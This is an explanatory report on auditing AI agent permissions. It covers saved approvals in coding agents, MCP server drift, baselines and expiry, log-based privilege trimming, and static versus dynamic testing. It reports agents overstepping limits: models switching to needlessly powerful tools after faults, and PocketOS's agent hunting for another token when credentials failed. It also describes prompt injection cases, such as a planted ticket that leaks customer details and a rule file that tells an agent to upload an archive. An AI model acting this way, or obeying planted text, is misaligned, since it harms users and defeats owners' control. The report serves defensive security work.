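The broadest evidence for agents is about the tools people install. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and used a language model to separate tools that change outside systems from those that only read or analyse. Measured by downloads, the share of usage going to tools that change outside systems rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser.

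This is good evidence that people are giving agents more authority, but it doesn't show that the authority is excessive. Stein had no record of the agents' jobs, and an agent that books flights needs to do more than read web pages. The study also didn't follow individual servers or agents over time, so new agents with powerful tools could account for the whole increase, even if no existing agent gained a permission.

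Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and they count installations instead of tool calls. Stein treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. This is a poor measure of how often tools are used, but it may be a reasonable measure of how often permissions are granted, because connecting an agent to a server often gives it all the server's tools.

Owners are also removing human checks. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

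### Saved approvals

Coding agents often ask before they run a command and offer to remember the answer. According to Anthropic, when a user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Claude Code saves the approval permanently for that command and project folder. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), saved approvals belong in a local settings file that developers don't share with their team. When Claude Code creates this file, it configures Git to ignore it (Anthropic), so a colleague who reviews the shared project will not see these approvals. In *Learning In Public*, one developer describes finding "loads of redundant commands" in such a file after approving too freely while learning to use Claude Code.

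A saved approval can also cover more than the command the user saw. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that when a user chooses "always allow" for one `git commit` command, OpenCode saves the pattern `git commit *`, which covers that command with any options. A newer version of OpenCode's permission system keeps approvals in a database, where a scanner that reads only settings files would miss them.

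*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measures how quickly such approvals build up. The researchers collected approvals by running ordinary command-line tasks, then tested the agents on other actions. Of the tested actions that would have needed approval on a fresh installation, the saved approvals let through 100% in the coding agent Goose after a single task. In Gemini CLI, they let through 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64.

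These figures depend on how broadly each program applies a saved approval, and they don't measure how often real users save one. Saving an approval tends to let the agent do more on its own without adding a permission, so counting tools would not detect the change.

### Tools that change under the same settings

If an agent's settings approve a whole MCP server, an update to that server can give the agent new tools without any edit to those settings. MCP servers change quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of servers' original tools and removed another 22.1%, while the average number of tools per server rose.

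An update can also change what an existing call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two releases of GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a code repository doesn't set the repository's visibility, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. The update made the tool safer, but a team that went back to version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault could publish private code. The paper also reports that releases with matching tool descriptions can treat the same call differently, so comparing descriptions won't catch every change.

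A tool's behaviour can change while its server's version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools drifted from their original behaviour, although every server still reported its original version. A different response doesn't prove that a tool can do more than before.

A reviewer can't use the public MCP registry's history to learn which release added a tool. Kraishan examined the registry's 72,606 version records and found that none included tool definitions.

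### Pinning versions and keeping a baseline

A team can control most of these changes with a routine that begins at the first review:

1. Pin every server, package and skill to the exact version that the reviewer examined.
2. Store a baseline, which is a record of the approved grants and everything that determines them.
3. Before each deployment, compare the current configuration with the baseline, and review any difference.
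4. Give each grant an owner and an expiry date.
5. Fetch each server's tool list regularly, and scan the server again if the list has changed.

Pinning prevents a local program from updating itself between reviews. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) points out that MCP has no equivalent of the package managers that handle versions in conventional software. Kapner and colleagues' scan of coding-agent setups found that many teams don't pin at all. A pin can't stop the operator of a remote server from changing its code. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the team needs to review new versions promptly.

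The baseline has to cover more than the main settings file. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies approvals tied to a single file's digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. In one demonstration, the approved file started a deployment, but other files specified the details. An edit to one of those files gave a cloud role permission to write to a storage bucket. The check still accepted the deployment because the approved file's digest hadn't changed.

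Hossen then examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved operation reads, and 296 of those (55%) did not change the approved file. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 71%. If a change to any file the operation reads required a new approval, reviewers would have had to re-approve about one commit in ten. Requiring approval after any change to the repository would have meant reviewing every commit, which would probably teach reviewers to approve without reading.

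Someone still has to identify the relevant files. When Hossen asked two coding agents to do this, they included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs but produced up to five different lists for the same task. Hossen recommends that a separate program compute the digest and check the agent's list independently, for example against the deployment tool's record of the files it read.

For the ticket agent, the baseline should contain the combined rules from all settings files, including local ones, along with each server's version, address and tool list. It should also contain the scopes that the ticketing and chat services report for each token. The comparison is then another subtraction:

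new grants = G now \ G in the baseline

Suppose an agent begins with only the two grants it needs. If a developer adds the shell, the result contains the shell. If its job shrinks instead, the result is empty because the agent has gained no permissions.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rescanning only the servers that have changed most often in the past misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the content the reviewer saw and rechecking all servers regularly.

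### Expiry dates and access reviews

An expiry date makes someone justify a permission again. If the ticket agent's permission to write to tickets ends after three months, the owner has to renew it, and may then remember that the agent no longer merges duplicates. Few agent systems work this way. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire.

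An agent can also keep permissions it no longer needs within a single task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 12 workflows and added up the unneeded capabilities available at each step. The average total was 26 when the agent held a fixed set of permissions for the whole task, and 13 when it gained them on demand but never lost them. The total was zero when each permission ended with the step that needed it, but only because the experiment assumed perfect knowledge of when that was. A real system would sometimes withdraw a permission too early.

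AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends combining automated checks with reviews by people. Software should alert the security team as soon as an agent's policy changes and continually check for unused or overly broad access. The team should deal with these findings every week. People should also hold formal reviews, more often for agents that can change production data than for those that only provide information. They should record what they found, what they changed and who approved it.

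Human review is necessary because a person may know things the software doesn't, such as that the agent will soon need an unused permission, that nobody expected a recent policy change, or that the agent's role in the business has shrunk. AWS warns against reviewing only once a year but gives no evidence on how much excess access different schedules remove. Its guidance also relies on AWS's own tools, so an owner would need another way to review the ticketing and chat tokens.

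### Trimming permissions by usage

Usage logs can help find permissions that an agent no longer needs. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that narrows AWS policies to fit recorded requests. The tool matches each request to the rule that allowed it. It then finds the narrowest version of each rule that keeps the rule's general form and still allows all the matching requests.

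In one example, teaching assistants may perform any action beginning with "Get" on any file in a course's storage. The log shows them only downloading files from the "fall" folder, so the tool limits the rule to downloads from that folder. The new rule covers the whole folder, not just the files in the log, so that the assistants can open new submissions.

The researchers tested the tool on 11 roles from four AWS accounts, using three months of logs. It removed an average of 76% of the permitted actions. To see whether the new policies were too strict, they built policies from the first part of each log and checked them against the whole log. All 11 policies built from the first half allowed every request, but one built from the first tenth allowed only 62%. That policy's log began with requests to create resources or write data, and other kinds of request came later.

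The test could not reveal a need that never arose in those three months. Suppose an agent needs an action at random times, on average once every T days. The chance that a log covering L days contains no example is:

P(no use) = e^(−L/T)

For a 90-day log, this gives:

| Average time between uses | Chance that the action looks unused |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% |
| 90 days | 37% |
| 365 days | 78% |

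Rare actions, such as restoring a backup or closing the year's accounts, can be the most important. A longer log is more likely to include them, but it also includes uses of permissions that the agent stopped needing months ago. The owner should therefore list known rare tasks before trimming permissions, and disable doubtful permissions in a way that is easy to reverse.

In a more severe trimming failure, the researchers' second version of the tool initially denied every request for all six roles they tested. This version takes a list of unused actions and adds a rule to deny them, but the unused actions had no common prefix that a narrower rule could use. After a correction, the tool removed an average of 57% of the permitted actions and preserved the rest. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool, Restricter, that also tightens individual rules using access logs.

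Agents add a difficulty because the model chooses its own actions, and some may be unnecessary. D'Antoni and colleagues assume the log contains no malicious requests. If the ticket agent once searched the chat history for background, or followed an instruction planted in a ticket, a log-based tool would treat the permission it used as needed. The reviewer therefore has to question used permissions as well as unused ones.

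## What does dynamic testing find that static inspection does not?

Usage logs show which permissions an agent uses after deployment. Dynamic testing can produce similar records beforehand. The three common kinds of test answer different questions:

| Test | What it might show for the ticket agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running a tool in a sandbox | The file tool can open a file outside its folder | Whether the model would ever ask it to |
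| Running the agent on ordinary tasks | The agent can write its summary without the shell | Whether some other task needs the shell |
| Attacking the agent with prompt injection | A planted ticket gets the agent to post customer details in the wrong channel | Whether a different attack, or a second attempt, would do worse |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the first test, the tester calls the tool directly, without a model. The other two tests need the model because they examine its choices.

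A successful call is strong evidence that a permission is usable. If a tester sends a request with the agent's token and the ticketing service deletes a dummy ticket, the agent's access includes deletion, even if the configuration files appear to rule it out. PocketOS could have used a throwaway storage volume to learn that its token for managing domains could also delete volumes. If an agent finishes its summary without deleting anything, that is much weaker evidence about its permissions, because it may still be able to delete tickets and may do so next time.

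### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent misuses a permission with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one misuse, the tester needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Misuse rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

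At one minute per run, 3,000 runs take 50 hours. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that runs once a day would have one misuse in about three years, and a company with 500 such agents should expect one every two days.

The same calculation shows that a short test can rule out little. None of the 20 attacks in Shavit's small live trial succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%.

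The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble what the agent will face in deployment. Three thousand runs on the same ticket mostly test that ticket. Attackers make this worse because they don't choose tickets at random and can keep rewording one until it works.

### Planted credentials in MCP-FSD

Because a local MCP server usually has its user's file permissions, often only the server's own code keeps a tool for one code repository inside that repository. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, built MCP-FSD to find tools that can read files beyond their proper scope. It combines static inspection with testing:

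1. A language model reads the server's code and reports places where a caller can choose a file path that the code doesn't check properly. Filters then select tools that might return a file's contents and that can run on a local machine.
2. MCP-FSD infers which folders each tool needs, using its description, inputs, code and launch settings. It plants a fake credential outside this boundary and a harmless file inside it.
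3. It runs the tool three times. The first run requests the credential without a sandbox, and the tool fails the test if its reply contains the planted text. The second requests the harmless file in a sandbox that enforces the boundary, to check that the tool still works. The third requests the credential again in the sandbox, which should keep it out of the reply.

The second run is a useful addition, because the nine-server test of mcp-sec-audit had no harmless case.

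One confirmed case was in Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control program. A tool that prepares files for saving accepted a file from outside the repository, and a second tool then displayed its contents. The static stage flagged the missing check in the first tool, but the server reads the file through an outside library, so the server had to be run to show that it returned the contents. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

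MCP-FSD made 10,304 static findings on 2,818 servers and confirmed 150 cases. These two numbers count different things, so their ratio of 1.5% doesn't measure the precision of the static findings. A static finding is a place in the code, while a confirmed case is a tool tested under a particular boundary. A mistake in one shared function might affect five tools and still count as one finding.

Most findings may also never have been tested. The filters favoured tools that return file contents over those that only write files or run commands, and they excluded servers that couldn't run locally. Huang and colleagues don't report how many candidates went through the three runs, so readers can't calculate the share that passed.

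A test can also fail to confirm a correct finding. In one case study, a tool wrote a file outside its storage folder. The researchers could see the file on the disk, but a test that looked only for stolen text in the reply would have missed it.

Two of the study's static classifiers had precision of 95% and 99.5% when checked against hand-labelled samples of about 300 items each. Those figures measure how well the classifiers recognise a type of flaw in code, which is easier than showing that an attacker could exploit it.

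Some of the 150 confirmed cases may not be real violations, because nobody measured the accuracy of the inferred boundaries. If a tool legitimately reads a settings file in another folder but MCP-FSD draws the boundary too tightly, the tool could produce the expected result in all three runs and count as a violation. More runs wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would all use the same boundary, so someone still has to decide where the boundary belongs.

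Getting servers to run was also a large obstacle. The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers, of which 7,222 qualified for an attempt to start them locally. About 86% of the Python servers and 73% of the JavaScript ones started, compared with 24% of those in Go and 12% of those in Rust. The confirmed cases are therefore weak evidence about servers in the less common languages.

### Servers on the public internet

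Some permissions depend on where a server runs, so a copy on a tester's laptop may behave differently from the deployed one. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four searches in July 2026 and confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla tested 414 of them, checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers.

One tool fetched any web address the caller supplied. Reading its code could reveal that it accepted every address, but not which internal services the server could reach. When Padilla gave it the address of a cloud service that issues credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service, but the delay is weak evidence because a slow connection failure could cause it too. The evidence was better for a document search tool, where a larger-than-normal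 reply suggested that a caller could change the database query.

In Padilla's study, 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth login, but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. Padilla also left out servers that rejected the test connection for lack of a login, which raises the figure. In the one search that counted servers with no credential check at all, 106 of 464 (23%) had none.

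The study also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands, but this count came from static inspection of the tools' names and descriptions. Padilla worked alone and hasn't yet measured the precision of the automated tests, so the 68 hand-checked vulnerabilities are the most reliable result. Many of them are software flaws that extend what a tool can reach, not excess permissions granted in a configuration.

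Live results also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in the third search, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. An owner can't assume that a missing server has been fixed, since the same code may return at another address.

### Reading and running 6,309 skills

The skill study by Pandey and colleagues is the largest direct comparison of the two methods for agents. A language model first read each skill's files, then an agent used the skill in a sandbox that recorded programs, tool calls and network traffic. For most skills, a second model from a different company then assessed the record. The researchers ran all but three of the 6,309 listings, including those that had looked safe in the file review, so they could see what a static filter would have excluded.

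| Flagged for risk by | Listings | Share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 978 | 29% |
| Static analysis only | 1,653 | 50% |
| Execution only | 708 | 21% |

"Risk" here means that a skill could expose the user to harm, whatever its author intended. Of the 3,339 flagged listings, static analysis found 79% and execution found 50%. Neither percentage measures recall, because there was no independent list of risky skills to compare against.

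Much of the disagreement arose because the methods detect different things. Static analysis found unvetted outside components in 703 listings, while execution found them in one. A skill's files may name a package that the agent never installs during a short session. Static analysis also flagged 776 skills for expanding the agent's authority beyond its task, compared with 182 for execution. Execution flagged more listings for problems that could spread beyond the skill itself, 730 against 526.

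One group of skills included a setup script that made lasting changes to the agent's configuration. None of the instructions mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it. Someone reading the files could easily find the script, but more test runs probably would not have revealed it.

The two methods also gave very different results for shell access. According to their files, half the skills could run shell commands, but the recordings show shell use for only 518 listings, about one in twelve. Part of the gap is expected because a single session uses few of a skill's functions.

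However, the one-in-twelve figure may not measure the skills at all. For most listings, the researchers ran the agent once with the skill and never without it. In a smaller batch, they also ran the agent without the skill, and it used a shell every time, so they couldn't attribute shell use to the skill.

The recordings also show 518 listings with shell use and 518 with reads of environment variables, which is suspicious because 518 is also the size of a batch whose files a different model analysed. If these are the same listings, the "one in twelve" figure reflects only the size of that batch. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

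Pandey and colleagues also compared what skills declared with what their files could do. Of the 770 skills that declared any tools, 457 (59%) left out at least one capability, 304 (39%) listed one they didn't appear to need, and 157 did both. Only 166 (22%) matched.

Because the list pre-approves tools, declaring too many is closer to over-privilege than declaring too few. Running the skills gave some support to the finding of understatement. Of the 91 skills that declared tools and used a comparable capability when run, 54 used one they hadn't declared. But the runs had no controls, so some of that activity may have come from the agent's normal habits.

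Metano Labs, the company behind the study, built and runs the scanner, so it has a commercial interest in the results. No outside group checked the scanner's labels. In 89 repeat scans, the scanner gave the same verdict on whether a skill was malicious 84% of the time.

The researchers read 140 randomly chosen harmless-looking skills in full and found no missed threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of harmless-looking skills were malicious. The check did not cover permissions. Signs of actual harm were rare. The files of 628 skills contained the lethal trifecta, but only three runs attempted transfers that the researchers classed as data theft.

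### What agents do on ordinary tasks

A configuration can show that an agent has both a narrow tool and a powerful one, but not which it will choose. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice without an attacker in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of their 544 simulated tasks came with three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the agent had up to five turns.

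Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 65%, for a small open model, and three models stayed below 10%. This happened more often after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrower tool and in 35 after trying two.

This is a good reason to remove surplus permissions even when no outsider can influence the agent. PocketOS's agent behaved similarly when it hit a credential problem and looked for another token. The exact rates may not hold in a real deployment, since the tools and faults were artificial and newer models may behave differently.

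Running ordinary tasks can also help establish which permissions an agent needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines rule files, which tell a coding agent how to work in a particular repository. A language model lists the permissions that a rule file requests. The system then runs the task once with all of them and once more for each permission, with only that one removed, starting from the same files every time. If the finished code passes the same tests with and without a permission, that permission was unnecessary for the task.

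In one example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the rule file also tells it to upload an archive to an outside computer. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to that computer. The agent can rename the function without any of these permissions. The tests of whether the agent succeeded must be based on the developer's request, because otherwise a rule file could define the upload as part of the task.

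Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. These are counts of files, not individual permissions. If one file in 100 contained an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 22% of the flagged files would contain one.

A tester could apply the same method to the ticket agent by running the summary job once with all nine grants, then nine more times with a different grant removed each time. The job should fail in the two runs that remove ticket reading or posting to the summary channel, and succeed in the other seven. This would identify all seven excess grants, whereas comparing scopes with code found at most one.

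The tester would need to repeat each run, because the model might write a poor summary by chance. Removing a tool must also remove the access it provides. An agent without its file-reading tool could still read files through the shell. Aletheia checks for this kind of overlap and draws no conclusion when the agent still has access through another tool.

Even a perfect result applies only to the tested task, so the tester would have to repeat the test for any other task, such as merging duplicates. Aletheia also removes one permission at a time, so it has the same problem with interchangeable permissions as SkillScope's replays.

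### Prompt injection with fewer tools

Removing tools from an agent should limit what an attacker can achieve. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tested this by running the same attacks while changing which of 100 tools the agent could see. The 240 attacks covered 80 tasks, with three versions of the planted text for each. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the dangerous tool named in the text.

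| Tools the agent could see | Average number of risky tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that step | 1.51 | 75% |
| Those that the next step needed | 0.20 | 25% |
| The same, with risky tools hidden until authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching (second row) removed about nine-tenths of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because it left the targeted tool in place. Removing many excess permissions therefore does not necessarily make an agent safer. All five arrangements let the agent finish its legitimate tasks.

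The agent in this test was a script that always obeyed the attacker if the tool was visible, so the percentages measure exposure. A real model might refuse. Iyer and Babu also tried the last two arrangements on seven language models, and every model gave the same results as the script, 25% and 0%.

The set-up probably produced this perfect agreement. The 25% is exactly the share of tasks in which the filter revealed a dangerous tool too early. The researchers also forced models to choose a tool wherever the software allowed it, so a cautious model may have had no safe choice. They didn't test the seven models with all the tools visible, so the study can't show how much a smaller set of tools helps a model that sometimes resists using a dangerous one.

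Shavit's recorded runs are better evidence on that point because they come from a real model that resisted some attacks. In those runs, filtering the tools reduced successful attacks from 45.7% to 6.5%. Neither study tested attackers who adapt to the restriction, for example by finding a harmful use for a remaining tool.

Attack success rates also vary widely between studies. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models connected to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools, and on average 84.8% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 91% when agents chose each step as they went and 79% when they planned first. The study didn't compare larger and smaller sets of permissions.

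That 84.8% and the zero out of 20 in Shavit's live trial come from different models, tools and attacks. An owner who wants to know whether a permission matters has to keep the model and attacks fixed and change only the permission. Weak attacks will make any configuration look safe. Replacing the model with a script that always obeys avoids this problem because it tests what the attacker could reach if the model failed completely. The result is close to what static inspection estimates and doesn't change when the owner switches models.

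### What Android tests reached and missed

Android researchers have compared static inspection and dynamic testing on the same system for much longer. After Stowaway, nearly all permission maps came from static analysis. Dawoud and Bugiel (2021), in *Bringing Balance to the Force*, returned to testing with a tool called Dynamo, which calls Android's methods with varied inputs and uses the resulting permission checks to choose what to try next.

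Dynamo's map, built by dynamic testing, shared 951 methods with Arcade, the most advanced static map at the time. Testing verified Arcade's entry for 76.1% of these methods, found 3.1% incorrect and found 10.6% incomplete. Dynamo mapped another 343 methods that Arcade missed, and Arcade mapped 247 that Dynamo missed, so about 62% of the 1,541 methods in either map were in both.

Much as in the earlier comparison by Bartel and colleagues, static analysis added irrelevant checks, and testing missed checks that only an unusual input triggers. Arcade's developers updated their map after seeing the results, which is probably the best use of such disagreements between the methods.

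The researchers also tested 33 weaknesses that another static tool had reported. They confirmed ten and showed that five were false alarms, which left 18 unresolved. As with MCP-FSD, an unconfirmed finding is not necessarily a false alarm.

More recent work suggests that both maps had large gaps. *Bamboo*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to read Android's methods and predict which permissions they need. It then generates small test programs, which people sometimes have to repair, and runs them on a simulated phone. It found 78% to 100% more links between methods and permissions than the earlier tools it was compared with, across three versions of Android.

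Code coverage, the share of a program that runs during a test, is a long-standing problem for Android testing. *Automated Test Input Generation for Android* (Choudhary et al., 2015) compared the main tools on coverage, faults found, ease of use and compatibility. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) reports that Monkey, which sends random taps and other events, had the highest coverage of the seven tools. It also describes a comparison with eight human testers, in which Monkey did well on screens full of buttons but poorly when an app required understanding or problem-solving.

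Low coverage is still a problem for dynamic testing. The random input that Samhi and colleagues used reached only about 8% of an average app's methods. *PADRAIG* (2026) presents a tool that covered an average of 16% more than competing tools on 19 apps, but notes that people still do most Android testing by hand.

Testers of agent tools face the same difficulty. Random text sent to the ticket-update tool would mostly produce "no such ticket", and the code that changes a ticket would never run, so the tester needs a real ticket number. Six of MCP-FSD's 150 confirmed cases appeared only when the request came inside a valid document of the type the tool expected, so a cruder test would have missed them.

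### Coverage, cost and working deployments

The methods differ in what they need as well as in what they find:

| | Static inspection | Dynamic testing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the files available, including code that no test triggers | Only what happens during the runs, including the model's choices and the provider's settings |
| Cost | Often seconds for a project | From under a minute to days, plus model fees and repeat runs |
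| Evidence of harm | An action appears possible | The action happened under test conditions |
| Working deployment | Not needed | Needed, with test accounts and realistic data |

Simple tests can be cheap. Aletheia checked a rule file in 44 seconds for $0.22, on average. But the cost rises quickly when a tester wants to detect rare behaviour, and model fees may be the smaller part. Zhang and colleagues automated the installation, monitoring and repair of their ten servers but still had to set up outside services and fill them with data.

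Running only the tools and skills that a static scan has flagged saves money, but in the skill study it would have missed the 708 listings that only execution flagged. Reporting only the findings that a run confirmed would have discarded 1,653 others. A team that can't test everything should therefore run a random sample of the items that look safe as well as the flagged ones, and keep credible static findings open when a test fails to reproduce them.

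For the ticket agent, a sensible first test is to try each token on dummy tickets and private test channels, which directly shows what the services allow. The next is to repeat the summary job without the doubtful grants. Attack tests can then focus on the grants that remain. The test tokens need the same scopes as the production tokens. If a developer creates a new read-only token for the test, an attempt to delete a dummy ticket will fail, but that result won't show whether the agent's production token can delete tickets.
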